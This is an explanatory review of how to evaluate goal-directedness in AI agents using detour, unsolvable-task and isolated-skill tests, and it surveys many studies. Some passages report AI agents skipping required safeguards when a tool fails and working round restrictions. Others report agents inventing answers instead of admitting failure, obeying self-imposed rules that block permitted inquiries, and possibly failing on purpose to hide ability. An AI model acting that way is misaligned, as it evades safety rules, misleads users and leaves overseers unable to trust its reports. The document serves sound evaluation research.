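If every obstacle in a test has a way round, persistence can only help an agent's score, whether it comes from a strong goal or from not noticing that nothing is working. An unsolvable condition distinguishes the two, because the right response there is to stop and report that the task can't be done. An agent that wants the user to have a correct figure has good reason to say that the figure is unavailable.

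Wang and colleagues included such a condition by giving agents only distractor functions. Elsewhere the paper describes the right functions as present but disabled, which would be a different test because the agent would learn from an error message why it was stuck. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually carried on. But the instructions allowed agents only to run more code or to stop with a correct solution. Qwen may have been following them more literally, so its extra effort is not evidence of a stronger goal. On the solvable questions, too, wrong answers tended to come from longer runs than right ones.

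Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, developed a way to make unsolvable tasks in bulk. They ran several models on ordinary tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools, which produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them for any remaining tool that could do the job, and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. The rest could still be solved with a substitute tool, which shows why someone should check even a carefully designed block by hand.

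The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The models still continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% of the impossible tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the most solvable tasks, about 60% compared with 51% for GPT-5.5, but it continued on 55% of the impossible ones. If the researchers had tested only solvable tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have looked more committed than GPT-5.5.

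Cheng and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave the correct answer to an "impossible" task. In 91 of the 100 such cases they examined, the model had answered without calling any tool. The team suspect that the models had memorised the answers, since the original tasks are public. Evaluators can therefore also use an unsolvable condition to detect routes they don't know about. If an agent still reaches the goal when every known route is closed, it has another route, and its successes in the main test may not be detours either.

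An agent that always refused would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unsolvable tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each task on which the agent should act with a similar one on which it should hold back. In one pair, the first version ends with a harmless file copy, and the second includes an instruction to delete the user's working directory. In the second, the agent should do the safe parts and hold off on the deletion until the user confirms it.

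On tasks with a clear right answer, agents so far seem to stop too early less often than they persist too long. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised unsolvable planning tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared solvable ones impossible in 1 of 1,440. Tian and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of runs ended directly after the first failed tool call. Both results suggest that trying again is close to a default and so reveals little about an agent's goal, though neither means that an agent would be right to stop more often on solvable tasks.

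An evaluator should record an honest report of failure, an invented answer and an exhausted step limit as separate outcomes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* points out that people or other software can still recover from an honest report, whereas an invented answer passes unnoticed into later steps. *Bench2Robust* includes episodes with no working route in its training but leaves them out of its main scores, because existing scoring systems give no credit for stopping correctly.

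### Obstacles that are rules

A fence is only a physical barrier to a dog, but an obstacle to an AI agent may also be a prohibition. A refused login may mean that the service is faulty or that its owner doesn't want the agent there, and in the second case an agent that finds a way round is breaking a rule.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what happens when the broken tool is a safeguard. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that it has authorisation, and upload the report. If the scanner fails, the agent can look for another scanner, which is a legitimate detour. It can also upload the report without a scan, which achieves the same goal but breaks a rule.

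The team gave seven models 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. When they made the safeguard fail, agents then dropped the required protection in 41 of 249 runs. When they placed faults at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so an evaluator who looked only at the result would have counted most of them as successful workarounds.

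Agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of the 251 runs without faults, when nothing was stopping them from following the rules. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard in response to a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing safeguard it had worked without protection from the start. Most of the models tested are older, so these rates may not apply to current agents. However, there is evidence of the behaviour outside simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had often worked round restrictions instead of stopping.

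These results make the usual interpretation of a detour less certain. An agent that uploads an unscanned report is probably pursuing the upload, perhaps very strongly. But an agent that stops may have been pursuing it just as strongly and given the rule priority. In that case, the test measures how the agent ranks two instructions. Ma and colleagues treat stopping as correct when the agent's authorisation has ended or no safe route remains.

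They also found that some agents stop at a rule because they haven't found the permitted way to satisfy it. In a further experiment, they added a gate that blocked any unprotected action. With a generic refusal message, DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks safely. When the message also included what was missing and how to supply it, the model completed all 35 runs that ended normally, using the same tools. GPT-4o mini improved from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, though that gain is less certain statistically.

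Agents can also fail because they follow rules that nobody set. Zhang and colleagues attributed 18.9% of the failures they classified to such self-imposed restrictions, with shares ranging from 2.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 29.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. In one run, Qwen had a request rejected because its evidence didn't fit the required procedure. It guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry when that record arrived. Five days later it was still waiting, although nobody had asked for the record.

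The team tested the effect of such notes by giving an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, a false note that it must not contact someone. They did this ten times at each of six points in the simulations. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of the 60 trials, and in only 8 after the team reworded the note without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note to explain that the model could ask questions but not make commitments, it inquired in all 60. It never attempted contact in 360 control trials in which the ban was real. The false note about what was permitted had kept the model from making an inquiry it was able and willing to make.

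### Separating a broken route from a forbidden one

The evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by stating the status of the route in the instructions. Suppose an agent has to find a sales figure that it normally gets from a sales database. Four versions of the task would look like this:

| Version | What the agent is told | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken route | The sales database is not working today. You may use any other tool you have. | Find the figure another way |
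| Forbidden route | You may not use the sales database. You may use any other tool you have. | Find the figure another way and leave the database alone |
| Forbidden goal | The sales figure is confidential. Do not obtain it from any source. | Stop and explain why |
| No route left | The sales database is not working today. You may use any other tool you have. | Try the other tools, then report that the figure is unavailable |

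The first and last versions have the same wording, so the agent can't tell from the instructions whether a detour exists. All four versions and the open-route baseline should also say that an honest report of failure is an acceptable answer. The baseline should permit any tool, since otherwise it would differ from the blocked version in more than the obstacle. The instructions should not name the alternative tool, because finding it is part of what the test measures.

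An error message must not appear to forbid what the instructions allow. Zhu and colleagues used twelve messages for permanent faults. Some, such as "Tool Not Found", report a breakdown. Others, such as "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", sound like prohibitions, and an agent that stops when it sees one may be behaving well. Under their scoring, however, the agent should switch tools whenever an alternative exists. An evaluator testing rerouting should use a message that can only mean a breakdown, as Wang's team did. Even then, some agents keep repeating the blocked call.

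The forbidden versions help interpret the broken one. If an agent finds the figure when the database is down but leaves it alone when it is confidential, its detour depended on permission as well as the goal. If the agent stops in every version, it may be treating all obstacles as prohibitions, or it may be unable to use the other tools.

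## Testing the detour skill on its own

An agent that stops at every obstacle may be unable to use the other route. To find out, an evaluator can run isolated skill tests, each covering one ability the detour requires, with the rest of the task removed or solved for the agent. Researchers use the opaque cylinder to test birds in this way.

A detour draws on at least five skills. The agent has to notice the block, find an alternative, choose it, carry it out, and remember the goal throughout. To test one skill, the evaluator supplies whatever the agent would otherwise have to discover in the other steps. For the agent that needs a sales figure while the sales database is down, the tests could look like this:

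| Skill | What the evaluator supplies | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the block | A record of the failed call to the database | Judge whether another call is likely to work |
| Find an alternative | The fact that the database is down for the day | Search the tools and list any that could supply the figure |
| Choose it | Descriptions of three tools, one of which holds the figure | Pick that tool |
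| Carry it out | The name of the right tool and a description of the figure | Obtain the figure |
| Remember the goal | A long record of a detour that ends with the figure | Finish the report that the user asked for |

The evaluator must not give the agent too much help. If the instructions for the fourth test contain the exact command, the agent only has to copy it.

Varying the quality of what the agent receives also helps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, measures a skill in three conditions: with no help on the earlier steps, with correct results for those steps, and with false ones. If an agent chooses badly from a list of tools it found itself but well from a correct list, its problem is probably in finding tools rather than choosing between them. A list of useless tools would show whether the agent checks what it receives.

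### RoboQuest's ten tasks

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated skills with full tasks in simulated kitchens. General-purpose AI models controlled a robot with one arm and a wheeled base, and the instructions always left out something the robot needed to know. Most of the tasks require much the same skills as a detour test, because the robot has to work out what it doesn't know, try something else when an action fails, and decide when it has done enough. They are not detour tests in the strict sense, since nothing blocks a route the robot already uses.

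The table gives each model's success rate in percent:

| Task | What the robot has to find out | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Storage | Which tokens unlock which compartments | 28 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Search Room | Where the target objects are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blackout Search | Where they are, in the dark with one lantern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
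| Painted Cubes | What is on the hidden faces | 30 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| Marked Mugs | What the labels underneath show | 38 | 16 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar Containers | How each box opens and what is inside | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle Box | In what order the bolts slide | 96 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 12 |
| Stamp Composition | What pattern each stamp prints | 14 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Wobbly Stand | Which legs are short | 10 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
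| Odd Parcel | Which parcels differ in weight | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All tasks | | 23.2 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 2.0 |

Each model played the same 50 instances of every task, for a total of 500 episodes per model. Before each decision, it received three camera images, data on the robot's position, and the number of its 200 decisions that remained. It then moved the arm, drove the base, waited or gave up. To finish, the robot had to press a physical button, and the first press ended the episode and fixed the score.

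An episode counted as a failure if even one cube was in the wrong bin, so the success rates leave out a lot of partial progress. With credit for partial results, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% instead of 23%. A specialised robot-control model that the team trained on 500 demonstrations of each task solved 2% of the puzzle boxes and nothing else.

### The same skills alone and in the full tasks

The team then tested the three best models on each of eight physical skills separately. Each test took place in a kitchen from the main evaluation, but with only one object and its target. The robot started right in front of the target, and the model received any information it would normally have to discover. There was no button to press. The test ended when the robot reached the goal or after 50 decisions.

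Each model had 20 trials per skill. Each cell in the table below gives the success rates, in percent, of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in that order. The last column gives the success rate for the same skill in the full tasks, if Liu and colleagues measured it. For opening things and taking objects out, this rate counts only the cases in which the robot tried. For the shim, the rate is a share of Wobbly Stand episodes.

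| Skill | Alone | In the full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 95 / 90 / 95 | – |
| Drive to an object and pick it up | 100 / 100 / 90 | – |
| Turn a cube | 100 / 100 / 100 | – |
| Open a drawer or cabinet | 50 / 60 / 30 | 90 / 78 / 75 |
| Take an object out of one | 70 / 60 / 60 | 79 / 94 / 81 |
| Open an unfamiliar container | 100 / 90 / 95 | 70 / 45 / 78 |
| Take an object out of one | 90 / 90 / 70 | 98 / 92 / 90 |
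| Put a shim under a short leg | 35 / 60 / 40 | 58 / 60 / 32 |

Claude Opus 5.5 opened 90% of the unfamiliar containers when the instructions explained the mechanism, but only 45% of those it tried in the full task, where it had to discover the mechanism itself. Opus 5.5 could therefore probably move the lids, but this doesn't show that it could open the other containers and did not care enough to. The isolated test removed the need to discover the mechanism as well as the rest of the task, and discovering a mechanism by trial and error is a skill. A separate result suggests that Opus 5.5 is weak at this skill, because its success at the puzzle box fell sharply when a cover hid how the bolts blocked each other.

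Drawers and cabinets gave the opposite result. All three models opened them far more often in the full tasks than in isolated tests, and successful openings took fewer decisions (10 on average for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 22 in isolation). The team suggest that the robot had adapted to the controls by the time it reached them in a full task, while each isolated test started from scratch. The models may also have picked easier drawers in the full tasks, where they chose which ones to try. Either way, an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-6 Astra was unable to open the half of the drawers it failed with in isolation. A few warm-up actions before the isolated test would make the comparison fairer.

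Opus 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra across all the isolated tests (81% against 80%), yet Astra succeeded 1.7 times as often in the full tasks. Physical skill therefore can't explain the gap. The team did not test searching, interpreting evidence or deciding when to stop in isolation, so the gap could come from any of these.

### Where the failures began

To find out what went wrong in the full tasks, Liu and colleagues had software apply fixed rules to the recorded episodes. For each requirement the robot had not met by the end, the software looked for the first error the robot never repaired. Each failed episode counted equally, however many requirements the robot missed.

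| First unrepaired error | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never uncovered the evidence it needed | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| The evidence was in its images, but it decided wrongly or did nothing | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| It chose a suitable action and carried it out badly | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Its action worked but disturbed something else | 13% | 7% | 12% |

In more than a quarter of the failures, a needed object was still inside a drawer, cabinet, box or cover that the robot had never opened. The hiding place had usually appeared in the model's images five times or more. In about another tenth, the object was in plain view and the robot left it there. Models also acted on too little evidence. For example, in 71% to 84% of the cases where a model put the wrong parcel in the answer box, it had not yet done enough weighings to tell whether that parcel was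 odd.

A comparison within the tasks supports this account. When some objects started out of view or under a cover, success fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. The number of requirements missed for lack of evidence rose by about half, but errors in handling objects did not increase.

These categories describe what was available to the model, which may differ from what it noticed. The software counts an object as seen if it covers at least 150 pixels of an image and is bright enough. A model that overlooked a mug in the corner of an image would therefore be listed in the second row of the table as making a wrong decision, even though its error was in perception.

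### Stopping too early

An unopened drawer can look like a lack of commitment, and Liu and colleagues describe many of the endings as giving up. Opus 5.5 chose to stop in 49% of its episodes, and none of the episodes that any model chose to stop had met the goal. GPT-6 Astra nearly always pressed the button, but in 62% of all its episodes it did so with the task unfinished.

Some of this behaviour makes sense for an agent that wants to succeed. When Opus 5.5 stopped, it typically had 24 decisions left. In the full tasks it needed about 26 to open a drawer, so in a search task it would often have run out before opening another. The instructions said that stopping, running out of decisions and submitting a wrong result all counted as failure, so an agent with little hope of finishing had nothing to lose by submitting. GPT-6 Astra's unfinished submissions may have been last attempts of this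 kind.

However, a shortage of decisions can't explain everything. GPT-6 Astra used 144 of its 200 decisions on average, so it often could have looked further. It may have misjudged the evidence, which would fit the errors with the painted cubes. The models wrongly rejected 22% to 37% of the cubes that met the stated rule, such as having exactly one painted face, but wrongly accepted only 5% to 10% of the others. The models would make more errors of the first kind if they assumed that unseen faces were blank. But a model trying to save effort might also guess that those faces were blank.

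Testing judgement separately would help to distinguish the two explanations. The evaluator could show the model a record of a search in which one drawer is still closed, and ask whether the search is complete based on that record. If the model answers yes, it may also have misjudged the evidence in the full task. If it points out the closed drawer but leaves that drawer closed when controlling the robot, poor judgement is a less likely explanation. The evaluator should then check that the model noticed the drawer during the full task, and allow it more decisions to see whether it keeps searching. An agent may well be pursuing the goal weakly if it knows the drawer is unchecked, can open it and has plenty of time, but still submits.

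A simpler method is to ask the model, just before it submits, what it hasn't checked. The question may prompt another search, so it belongs in a separate set of runs.

### Choices in designing a skill test

The skill test can take the same form as the main task or a different one. A test in the same form is a better guide to whether the agent could have made this particular detour, so it was sensible to reuse the kitchens from the main evaluation. However, an agent may pass such a test by remembering a routine. A test in a different form guards against this, but an agent may fail it only because the new form is harder. The pheasants' peck counts on two detour tasks were almost unrelated, so an evaluator should not assume that two tests measure the same skill just because they appear to. One reasonable compromise is to keep the form and change the details, such as which tool holds the figure.

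The evaluator also has to decide whether to explain the skill or demonstrate it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that worked examples in a prompt partly serve to get a model to attempt the right task. This makes them useful for testing the skill on its own, but they can be harmful in the main test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open models examples of simple tasks and then asked them to combine the skills. The examples could lower performance because the models had trouble recognising which skill belonged to which step. It is therefore safer to use a plain instruction by default and keep demonstrations in a separate conversation.

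As with the open-route baseline, one trial is not enough. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several accidental reasons for a single failure, including ambiguous wording, unstable output and software that misreads the answer. Even 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent succeeds in 18 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it succeeds in all 20, its long-run failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 successes in a row.

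Running more trials can also teach the skill that they are supposed to measure, as may have happened with the pheasants that trained with a fixed barrier. With a language model, unlike with a bird, an evaluator can prevent this by starting every trial in a fresh conversation, provided that the harness doesn't save notes between trials. The skill tests then can't affect the main test. If the agent keeps a memory, the evaluator can give half of the copies the skill tests first and the other half the main test first, and compare the results.

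### The agent also has to try

An agent that doesn't try will fail an isolated test whatever its abilities, which is a serious objection to this approach.

Poor effort on the skill test can also hide weak pursuit of the goal. Suppose an agent could retrieve the figure 90% of the time but, because it doesn't try hard, succeeds only 60% of the time in both the skill test and the detour. Its performance in the detour then matches its measured ability, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that it did its best.

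Harding and Sharadin propose defining capability as reliable success when the model tries, which makes this dependence explicit. To avoid making claims about a model's will, they define trying by what best explains the output. If the model is trying to do a task, its output should change when a relevant detail of the task changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. For example, a model told to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer 57 if the sum becomes 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add.

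Their procedure for testing a capability follows from this:

1. Write many versions of the task.
2. Run them under several conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Discard every output that was not an attempt at the task, using a test of attempts fixed in advance.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under at least one of the conditions, it reliably succeeds in the attempts that remain.

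If an agent in a detour test calls the second tool with a badly formed date, and changes the date when the request changes, it is trying but lacks some skill. If it returns the same apology whatever the user asks for, it is not trying, so its failures are weak evidence about what it can do.

This procedure works less well when an agent rarely tries, because few attempts remain after step 3. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in that case and suggest examining the model's internal states. They also discuss a harder case, a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it is able to. Similarly, an agent might be so strongly trained to repeat failed calls that it never starts a detour on its own, although it uses the second tool perfectly when told to. Reporting both facts is more informative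 than deciding whether to call that agent "able".

#### Making the small task easy to attempt

The simplest reply to the objection is to make the skill test so short and explicit that even a weakly motivated agent is likely to complete it. The test should state what counts as success and require only a few steps. Everitt and colleagues rely on this idea when they assume that small subtasks need less goal-directedness than the longer tasks they make up.

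In experiments that Everitt and colleagues ran in early 2025, an agent could measure a toy block as often as it liked, and each measurement contained some random error. Every model took more measurements per block when estimating a height was the whole task than when it was the first step in building a tower. The larger task's longer text did not explain the difference. So these models put more effort into the small task, though perhaps not their full effort. Everitt and colleagues also accept that the larger task might motivate an agent more.

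#### Varying the incentive

Another reply is to vary how much reason the agent has to care and see whether its skill score changes. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. On a tower-building task, encouragement raised its performance and discouragement lowered it. Even when encouraged, the model performed far below what its measured abilities would have allowed.

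If encouragement raises the score on an isolated skill test, the earlier score understated the agent's ability. If the score doesn't change, the evidence for inability becomes only somewhat stronger, because a sentence of encouragement may be a poor incentive for a language model, and its effect is much less well understood than that of offering food to a hungry animal.

#### Brief fine-tuning

Someone with access to a model's internal parameters can train it briefly on the skill and see how quickly it improves. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally define a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little extra training gets it to do the task well faster than learning from scratch would. They need this definition to distinguish models that pursue the wrong goal from models that are unable to pursue the right one. Harding and Sharadin likewise treat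 success after a little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

The difficulty is that training may teach the skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise in both cases. They propose measuring how much the model learned. Their measure adds up the model's prediction error on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtracts the error that the finished model would make on the same number of new examples:

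excess description length = total error while learning − (number of examples × final error per new example)

The result is an estimate of how much generally useful information the training put into the model. If a large improvement came with little new information, it would be easier to believe that the model already had the skill. The test is still not simple, because one example can sometimes settle a great deal, such as which of two rules applies. As a precaution, researchers can give the same brief training to a comparable model that is known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as fast, the training probably taught the skill.

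#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for an ability without relying on the agent's answers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small programs that try to decode information from a model's internal activity. If a probe can decode an obstacle's location, the model probably represents that location, even if its answers never mention the obstacle. The model may still not use that information when choosing an action.

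### Why a pass is more informative than a failure

Trying still matters despite these replies, which matter most when an agent fails. An agent that passes a well-designed skill test must have the skill and enough motivation to use it there, but one that fails may lack either. An agent may also fail on purpose to hide its ability, and an ordinary skill test can't distinguish this from inability.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes cognitive diagnostic models, which come from educational testing and make this difference precise. These models link each question to the skills it requires, and they allow for the chance that a person with the skills slips or a person without them guesses correctly.

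Suppose an agent with the skill fails a test 30% of the time (for any reason, including not trying), and an agent without it passes 2% of the time by luck. A pass is then 35 times as likely from an agent with the skill as from one without it (70% against 2%), while a failure is only about three times as likely from an agent without the skill as from one with it (98% against 30%).

This advantage disappears if the test is easy to pass by luck. When an agent picks one of three tools, a random guess succeeds a third of the time, so an agent with the skill is only about twice as likely to pass a single test as one that guesses. If the tools are reordered each time, an agent that guesses will choose correctly five times in a row only about once in 240 attempts. Repeated failures can rule out bad luck, but they don't show that the agent lacks the skill, because an agent that is consistently unwilling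 to do the task will also fail every time.

### Combining the skills

An agent may pass all five tests and still be unable to make the detour because it can't combine the skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a small language model performed each of its separately trained skills perfectly. When it had to combine them, its median success rate was 0%, and no pair of skills reached 10%.

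Larger models have this problem to a lesser degree. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model fails a combined problem even though it can solve each step separately. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons at length before answering. For two DeepSeek models, reasoning reduced the rate from 41% to 31%. All four models are old, so current ones may do better.

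Part of the explanation may be that a combined task produces situations that separate practice doesn't. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a model switches between skills, the second skill may receive a kind of input that was rare in training. For instance, an agent taking a detour has to choose a new tool after a page of error messages, whereas in the isolated test it starts with a tidy list.

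Robots show a similar drop. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATOM-Bench*, trained five robot-control models on 30 single-skill tasks, such as pouring or picking an object by colour, and then tested them on 24 new combinations. They used real robots and ran 2,700 trials. On the single-arm robot, the best model, Pi0.5, scored 83% on average on the skills that the combined tasks required, with credit for partial progress. On the combined tasks it scored 30%, and it fully completed only 16% of them. To estimate how much of the failure comes from combining, the team use this formula:

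share due to combining = (skill score − combined score) ÷ (1 − combined score)

The share for Pi0.5 averaged 74% across the tasks. The formula probably overstates the problem, because it compares the combined score with the average of the separate skills. If a task needs four skills in a row and each works 83% of the time, all four will work only about 48% of the time, even if combining them adds no difficulty.

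One way to test directly whether an agent can combine steps is to solve the steps for it one at a time. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) did this with reasoning problems and six small language models. In one problem, a model has to work out what someone earns from selling eggs by adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting them from the total and multiplying by the price. The model fails both unaided and when given the result of the addition, but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction. It can therefore multiply, but can't do the subtraction and the multiplication together. If it also passes a separate test of subtraction, its problem is combining the two steps.

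For the sales figure, the evaluator could run the same task at five levels of help:

1. The database fails and the agent gets no help.
2. The agent also learns that the database will be down all day.
3. It also learns which other tool holds the figure.
4. It also learns what to ask that tool for.
5. It also receives the figure and only has to finish the report.

An agent that passes every isolated test but starts to succeed only at level 3 can probably find an alternative when that is its only job, but not while also handling the rest of the task.

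Each level also shortens the task, which may be enough to make a weakly motivated agent do better. Giving an agent several versions of a problem also gives it several chances to be right, and An and colleagues counted a problem as solved with help if the model answered any of the helped versions correctly. When they replaced the supplied results with uninformative text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%, so the extra wording alone was not responsible. A detour evaluation can include a similar control and extra runs without help.

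Finally, an agent may have every skill but not realise how they fit together. Everitt and colleagues warn that poor performance then reflects weak planning rather than weak pursuit of the goal. The models they tested almost always understood the order of the steps, but on three of the four main tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. For a detour, the evaluator can describe the plan without solving any of it, by telling the agent to look for another source if one fails and then return to the report. If this is enough for the agent to succeed, it had the skills and was willing to use them, but had not put the plan together by itself.

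## Checking what the agent perceives and what it can do

In an isolated skill test, the evaluator tells the agent about the obstacle, but in the main test the agent has to notice it without help. An agent that switches tools correctly when told the database is down may miss the same fact in the middle of a long error log. It may also know what to do but be unable to do it through the harness's controls. The evaluator therefore also has to check perception and action under the conditions of the main test.

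### Crows and the experimenter's hand

A failure of perception can look just like a failure of restraint. An animal that goes back to the old container in the A-not-B task may have failed to follow the experimenter's hand to the new one, rather than failed to suppress its old response.

Loyant and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this explanation with 14 wild-caught New Caledonian crows. Nobody had ever required the birds to attend to a person's actions or a moving reward. The researchers gave them the A-not-B task before and after training. Some crows learned to track food that a person moved by hand, while others practised an unrelated choice task that also required restraint. The crows trained to track food were more likely to pass the second time. General practice at being tested or at holding back can't easily explain this, because the other group had it too.

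The trained crows did about as well as non-human primates, although species other than primates had done badly on this task in the 36-species comparison. But while one trained crow chose correctly in all five of its later trials, another did so in only two. The second bird may still have been losing track of the food, or it may also have had trouble with restraint.

### Four checks of perception

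An evaluator can't assume that an AI agent has registered an obstacle just because the harness displayed it. Four checks help:

- Ask where the obstacle is. The evaluator copies the run just before the agent's next move, and asks the copy what is in the way and what it blocks. Asking in the original run might draw the agent's attention to the obstacle and change the result.
- Replace images with text. An agent that works from screenshots or camera images receives a written description of the same scene.
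- Change the encoding. The evaluator writes the same scene in another form, such as a list of coordinates instead of a drawing made of symbols.
- Reveal hidden state. The agent sees things that it would otherwise have to discover or remember, such as the far side of a wall or a list of the calls that have already failed.

If the agent makes the detour after one of these changes, its earlier failure probably involved perception or memory and is weak evidence about its goal. The evaluator should still check what else the change did. A written description that mentions only the obstacle can give away the solution, so it should include irrelevant details too. Revealing hidden state also removes the need to explore, which may have been the harder part of the task.

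A correct answer from the copy shows that the agent can find the obstacle when someone asks about it, though the original may not have been looking. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since describing a scene is a skill of its own. It is therefore worth combining the question with one of the other checks. (Making the obstacle more noticeable, without describing it, is a separate experiment.)

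### A language model in a maze

Researchers can also try to decode from a model's internal activity what it has perceived. Raghu Arghal and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The model received a text drawing of a grid that showed walls, open squares, its own position and a goal. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, moving up, down, left or right at each step.

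The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from fully open to a maze with no loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the team made ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped each run after 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell as the task became harder, from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in the mazes. The instructions and the goal stayed the same, so limited skill is a more natural explanation than weaker commitment to the goal.

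The team then rotated the grids, reflected them, flipped them across the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as preferring to go right. This result does not rule out perceptual errors in general. A rotated grid still uses the same symbols, and a model that struggles to read dense drawings will struggle with them in any orientation.

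Hiding part of the grid had a much larger effect. In a preliminary version, fog covered each square until the agent had seen it from within three squares. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also retraced its steps and returned to dead ends, but it didn't run into walls. More reasoning did not help GPT-OSS-20B. The models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and hardly ever about past moves. Arghal and colleagues dropped this version because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. An agent that wanders in fog may still be goal-directed when it can see the whole grid.

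### The useless key

One set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half.

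The team suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress the association. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. A model that reads this may fetch a key just in case, particularly if it has not checked whether the grid contains a door.

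This attraction to the key had little effect on the model's performance. Wrong moves made up less than 3% of all moves in the version without a door, so the 75% describes few moves. With two routes, the model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Still, in a detour test, an agent that goes out of its way to reach an object may not have adopted it as a new goal. The evaluator can remove the passage about keys from the instructions, or ask a copy of the agent whether there is a door.

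### Scoring the model's moves against its own map

An agent with a false picture of the grid can make a wrong move for a good reason. If it thinks the goal is on the left, going left is what a goal-directed agent would do. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases as follows:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason about its move.
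2. They combined this record with the coordinates of one square, and trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, to tell whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.
3. They applied the probe to every square, which gave a decoded map of the whole grid.
4. They took the likeliest position of the agent and of the goal on this map, and worked out the shortest routes between them.
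5. They checked whether the model's actual move lay on one of these routes.

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share varied with wall density, from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in the mazes. The team attributes a substantial fraction of the model's failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

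This is exactly the kind of evidence an evaluator needs to excuse a failed detour, so it is worth asking how strong it is.

#### What chance would give

A wrong move can fit the decoded map by chance. For example, if the goal is up and to the right across open floor, two of the four possible moves lie on a shortest route. The chance rate therefore depends on the layout. The study does not report this rate, so readers cannot tell how far 57.9% is above chance.

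Random moves would also be too easy a comparison. A model that just heads roughly toward the goal and ignores walls will walk into dead ends, and those moves will often look right on any map that has the goal in about the right place and some walls missing. Its wrong moves would match the decoded map even if it had never used anything like a map.

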